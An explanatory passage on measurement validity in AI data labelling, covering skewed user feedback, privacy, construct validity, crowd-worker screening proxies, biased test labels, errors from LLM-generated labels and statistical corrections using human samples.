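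The evidence is thin, because the researchers asked most questions only once per condition, and ChatGPT's answers vary even when the condition stays the same. By the study's measure of shared words, the Republican user's answers from instructions and from memory had an overlap of 0.23, about the same as the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic users' answers with memory. The argument therefore depends on the researchers' reading of the answers. Memory is on by default, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite research finding that users don't understand how it works.

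### Silent users and the cost of asking

Most feedback comes from people who chose to give it, and they may differ from those who didn't. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update reports what share of users click the thumbs buttons, or who those users are. Suppose a chatbot has 800 users who write in White Mainstream English and 200 who write in African American Language. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second rate a reply, the developer receives 40 ratings from the first group and 2 from the second. The second group makes up 20% of users but gives less than 5% of the ratings, so its views would have very little effect on a single reward based on all the ratings.

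The developer could give the two ratings more weight, but two people would then represent 200. People who found the chatbot useless may already have stopped using it. Unlike a feedback button, a paid survey such as PRISM can recruit some of the people who stay silent.

Correcting the imbalance also requires knowing which group each user belongs to. Asking puts users' privacy at risk, because answers about religion, ethnicity or gender become more sensitive when a company stores them beside private conversations. In PRISM, participants gave informed consent, appeared under pseudonyms, described their ethnicity and religion in their own words and could choose "Prefer not to say", but Kirk and colleagues warn that privacy risks remain. People with the most to fear from exposure are probably the most likely to decline, so the data may be least complete for the groups a developer most needs to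 hear from.

Guessing a user's identity instead of asking about it is still intrusive, because the system may act on a sensitive assumption that the user never agreed to and can't easily correct. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether and how that inference affects the replies.

Developers often don't need to know a user's identity for everyday personalisation. Someone who wants recipes without pork can ask for them without saying whether the reason is religion, health or taste. Checking whether a chatbot serves Muslims as well as others requires knowing who is Muslim, but developers could ask volunteers in a separate survey instead of recording every user's religion in their account.

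## When do proxy labels give valid conclusions about people?

A developer who wants to compare how well a chatbot serves Muslims and other users still needs a way to score the replies, even if volunteers state their religion. If the scores measure the wrong thing, the comparison will be misleading no matter how many volunteers take part.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies concepts from the social sciences to this problem. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and the rule they use is an *operationalisation*. For example, the construct might be "offensive to gay people", and the operationalisation might be "two out of three crowd workers ticked 'offensive' after reading the sentence alone". *Construct validity* is the degree to which the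 measurement captures the construct.

One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where some programmes give extra support to patients with complex conditions. To find the patients with the greatest needs, many health systems used models that predict the cost of a patient's future care. But people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients that one cost-prediction model selected were Black.

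Validity differs from *reliability*, which is whether repeated measurements give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe seven aspects of it, which the table applies to a dataset of "offensive" labels.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the labels |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible? |
| Content | Whose idea of offence do they use, and do they cover all of it? |
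| Convergent | Do they match other measures of offence that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Do they partly measure something else, such as swearing or dialect? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts, such as whether the people insulted leave the forum? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support well-founded theories about offence? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when a developer uses them? |

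### What agreement leaves out

Agreement among annotators is a form of reliability, so it can't answer most of these questions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain why by splitting each label into parts:

label = true value + error from the item + error from the annotator + momentary error

An ambiguous text can mislead every annotator in the same way. An annotator may also have a lasting tendency, such as strictness, and may make mistakes when tired. Averaging many labels doesn't remove errors caused by the text or by a tendency that all the annotators share. Agreement measures don't detect these errors either, because they measure only differences between annotators. If three people see only the gardener's sentence about killing "them all tonight" and all wrongly mark it as a threat, they agree perfectly.

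This version of the formula assumes one true value for each item. Chew and colleagues also let the true value vary between annotators, which makes more sense for questions such as what people find offensive. They offer a way to judge which version suits a dataset. They demonstrated it on a language-inference task, where annotators judge how one sentence relates to another, so it is still unclear how well it works for offence.

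### How requesters choose whom to trust

Developers use proxies to judge the quality of workers as well as the opinions of users. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people in the United States who had posted data tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. These "requesters" often knew very little about the workers, and many thought of them as the general public. But they worried a great deal about "bad actors" who answer carelessly to get paid.

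Many requesters screened workers by their approval rating, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted. One set the minimum at 98% and another at 99%. The number of past tasks they required ranged from 50 to 1,000. They then checked submitted work for suspiciously fast answers, repeated choices of the same option, failed attention checks and disagreement with the majority. One relied on a stereotype, judging from workers' writing whether their "ethnic background" fitted the country they were supposed to be in.

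Rothschild and colleagues argue that these proxies lack both reliability and validity. They consider the proxies unreliable because every requester applies a different version. This shows that there is no common standard, but one requester's threshold could still give consistent results. Their argument about validity is stronger. Someone who draws boxes around objects all day will be faster than the requester who set the time limit, so a rule against fast work may exclude the most skilled people. A rule that requires native English speakers excludes fluent immigrants. Approval ratings also depend on how fairly past requesters behaved, and some reject good work to avoid paying for it.

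For questions of opinion, rejecting work that disagrees with the majority is probably the most harmful practice, because its effects can build up. Suppose requesters reject every submission that differs from the majority, and a worker sees an insult that others miss in 3% of tasks. The worker's approval rating falls to 97%, which excludes them from tasks that require 98%. The annotators on those tasks will then agree more, partly because earlier requesters rejected answers that disagreed.

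The study didn't examine any labels, so it can't show how often these proxies exclude good workers. Some may work well. One requester found that workers with Amazon's "Master" badge cost more per task but less overall because their results were "just so much better".

### Tests that share the model's bias

A biased label is particularly hard to detect if developers use it both to train a model and to test it. In this invented example, a developer trains a model to flag abuse, using labels from annotators who often mistake harmless African American Language (AAL) for abuse. The developer then tests the model on 1,000 new posts in AAL and 1,000 in White Mainstream English (WME), labelled by the same annotators.

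| | WME posts | AAL posts |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive according to speakers who know the context | 100 | 100 |
| Abusive according to the annotators | 100 | 250 |
| Flagged by the model | 118 | 265 |
| False alarms, judged by the annotators' labels | 18 of 900 (2%) | 15 of 750 (2%) |
| False alarms, judged by the speakers' labels | 18 of 900 (2%) | 165 of 900 (18%) |

The annotators and the model both flag every post that the speakers consider abusive. By the annotators' labels, the model is about 98% accurate for both varieties, with equal false-alarm rates, so the developer would conclude that it treats both groups alike. But by the speakers' labels, the model is about nine times as likely to flag a harmless post in AAL as one in the other variety.

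A better model would also fail the same test. If a model flagged exactly the 100 posts in each variety that the speakers consider abusive, it would appear to miss 60% of the abuse in AAL and none in WME when scored against the annotators' labels. A developer who wanted equal error rates might then retrain it to flag more AAL posts.

The original model flags more than twice as many AAL posts as WME posts, which suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because one sample could contain more abuse. The developer needs a measure that doesn't share the annotators' mistake. Researchers discovered the problem with healthcare costs by looking at patients' health, which the model had not used, and *ModelCitizens* tested its models against in-group labels. Using a measure with the same flaw gives what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts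 use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It counts new arrests as new crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, even though police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders.

### Wrong conclusions from machine labels

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, then compare groups using those labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published research, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another, such as in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong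 if it differed from the one human labels supported.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

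More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but didn't eliminate them. If a model mislabels a random 10% of texts, a category that makes up 5% of them will appear to make up 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). The same errors shrink a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups to 16. A model that mislabels one group's texts more often can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. Agreement between human annotators was unrelated to how often wrong conclusions occurred.

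A dishonest researcher could also have found a "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, by choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts per task.

The 31% partly reflects a strict definition of error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts the conclusions as opposites, although the evidence is almost the same. Mistakes were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, and a limit of 20 tokens per answer left them almost no room to reason. Newer models may well do better. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the study provides little evidence about questions of opinion, where one correct label may not exist.

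### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Researchers can correct a model's average error if people also label a random sample of the texts. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as offensive to a group. Members of the group then judge 400 of the texts, one member per text. The model marks 29% of these 400 as offensive and the members mark 18%, so the model's rate is 11 points too high in the sample. The correction adds the gap between the human and machine rates to the model's overall rate:

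30% + (18% − 29%) = 19%

This removes the model's average bias, but the estimate may still be imprecise. Suppose the model alone flags 15% of the 400 texts, and the members alone flag 4%. The gap for a single text is then −1 in 15% of cases, +1 in 4% and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.11² = 0.178. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically strays through chance, is:

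√(0.178 ÷ 400 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.022

Using the 400 human labels alone gives an estimate of 18% with a smaller standard error:

√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.019

The model agrees with the members on 81% of texts, yet adding its 10,000 labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. Correction can therefore remove the bias from a poor proxy without making the proxy useful. If the model flagged only 5% of the texts when the members did not, and the members flagged only 2% when the model did not, the standard error would be about 0.014. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 780 of them.

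More refined methods give the machine labels a weight, *w*:

human rate in the sample + *w* × (machine rate in all texts − machine rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the correction above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. In the example, a weight of about 0.4 gives an estimate of 18.4% and lowers the standard error to about 0.017, as if the researcher had roughly 130 more human labels. So even this mediocre model helps somewhat if the researcher gives it a low enough weight. Confidence-driven inference, one of the two corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested, estimates such a weight from the data.

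With 100 human labels, this method kept false positives to about the intended 5%. But the two corrections also missed real differences far more often than simply mixing human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using only the human labels gave the best results on average, though with 1,000 of them about 20% of conclusions were still wrong. This comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the full set of those labels defined the right answer, and for several tasks 1,000 labels covered more than half of the texts.

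A correction also can't show which texts the model got wrong, however good the formula, because it only improves an average. The average is enough for a sociologist who wants to know how common offensive posts are, but a developer who wants to train a filter needs the individual labels, which are as biased as before.

The sample also has to be random, or the researcher has to know each text's chance of selection and adjust for it. Most importantly, the correction treats the human labels as correct. If outsiders label the 400 texts without seeing their context, the corrected estimate will reproduce their mistakes. The design of the labelling task can also matter more than the sampling error. In an experiment reported in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), the share of "offensive" labels varied from 52% to 59% across five designs of the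 same task.

### Correcting by group

A single corrected figure still hides disagreement between groups, so *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* applies the correction to each group separately. After collecting some human ratings at random, the method predicts which kinds of annotator the model represents worst and collects more ratings from them. It then adjusts the estimates to account for some annotators being more likely to be selected than others.

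The main tests used 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from Pei and Jurgens's data, and each method had access to 200 human ratings. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from each age group's average in the full data. The first row gives the best result from three types of prompt.

| Method | Politeness, aged 50+ | Politeness, average of three age groups | Offensiveness, aged 50+ | Offensiveness, average of three age groups |
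|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 11.5 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Corrected, random sample | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Corrected, targeted sample | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Correction made a very large difference for offensiveness. GPT-5.2's labels alone also gave misleading confidence intervals, the ranges meant to show where the true value probably lies. Even with the best type of prompt, only 53% of these intervals contained the group's actual average, compared with 95% after either correction. More machine labels don't solve this, because they narrow the interval around the wrong value. Correction helped little for politeness.

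The targeted sample, the paper's main innovation, slightly improved the offensiveness estimate for people over 50, the group that GPT-5.2 represented worst, but it made the average across age groups worse. The paper presents the method as a way to help the worst-represented group, not as a general improvement.

The numbers of people involved were also small. For politeness, targeting raised the average number of ratings by people over 50 from 9 to 12. Judging by the random samples, the full data contained only about 46 ratings from this age group, so even the "true" average is an estimate of what older Americans think, with a standard error of about 7 points. Each result comes from only 20 repetitions.

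Targeting can help only if a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The researchers tested another model on three more datasets and found no clear group differences in the data on irony or on hate speech about Brexit. In the data on sarcasm, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time, though with so many comparisons this gap could be due to chance. Targeting reduced the error for Black raters from 8.7 points to 8.2, but raised the average error across ethnic groups from 8.6 to 9.5. The researchers sensibly recommend checking the first random ratings for group differences before choosing a targeted sample.

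The study also tested a cheaper measure, which is to show the model some texts that people have already rated. This cut Claude Haiku 4.5's average error on offensiveness from 28.9 points to 5.3. But none of the eight models gave reliable confidence intervals on its own with any type of prompt. Developers who use such examples still need a separate sample of human ratings to check whether the examples worked.

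### People who check a machine's labels

A common compromise is to have a model suggest labels and people correct them. This is faster than labelling from scratch, but people may accept the model's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

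Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more mistakes through than the other half, presumably because accepting a figure took less work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no real difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start.

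Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Stereotyped labels may be more like the mistakes about reporting rules, because an annotator has to know something about the group to notice them.

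Beck and colleagues didn't include anyone who worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much the suggestions lowered accuracy. The task also had objective answers and didn't involve social groups. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment closer to judgements about people. Participants choosing between job applicants showed little bias on their own but followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. The recommendations and CVs were artificial, and real employers might be more careful.

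When annotators accept the same suggestions, they agree more whether or not the suggestions are right. This can also bias the correction described above. Suppose the 400 group members see the model's label before judging each text, and accept a third of the 15% of labels they would otherwise have rejected. Their rate rises from 18% to 23%, and the corrected estimate rises from 19% to 24%. Its standard error falls from 0.022 to 0.019 because members and model agree more often. The estimate looks more precise but is further from what members would have said unprompted. Researchers should therefore collect the human sample before anyone in it sees the model's labels.
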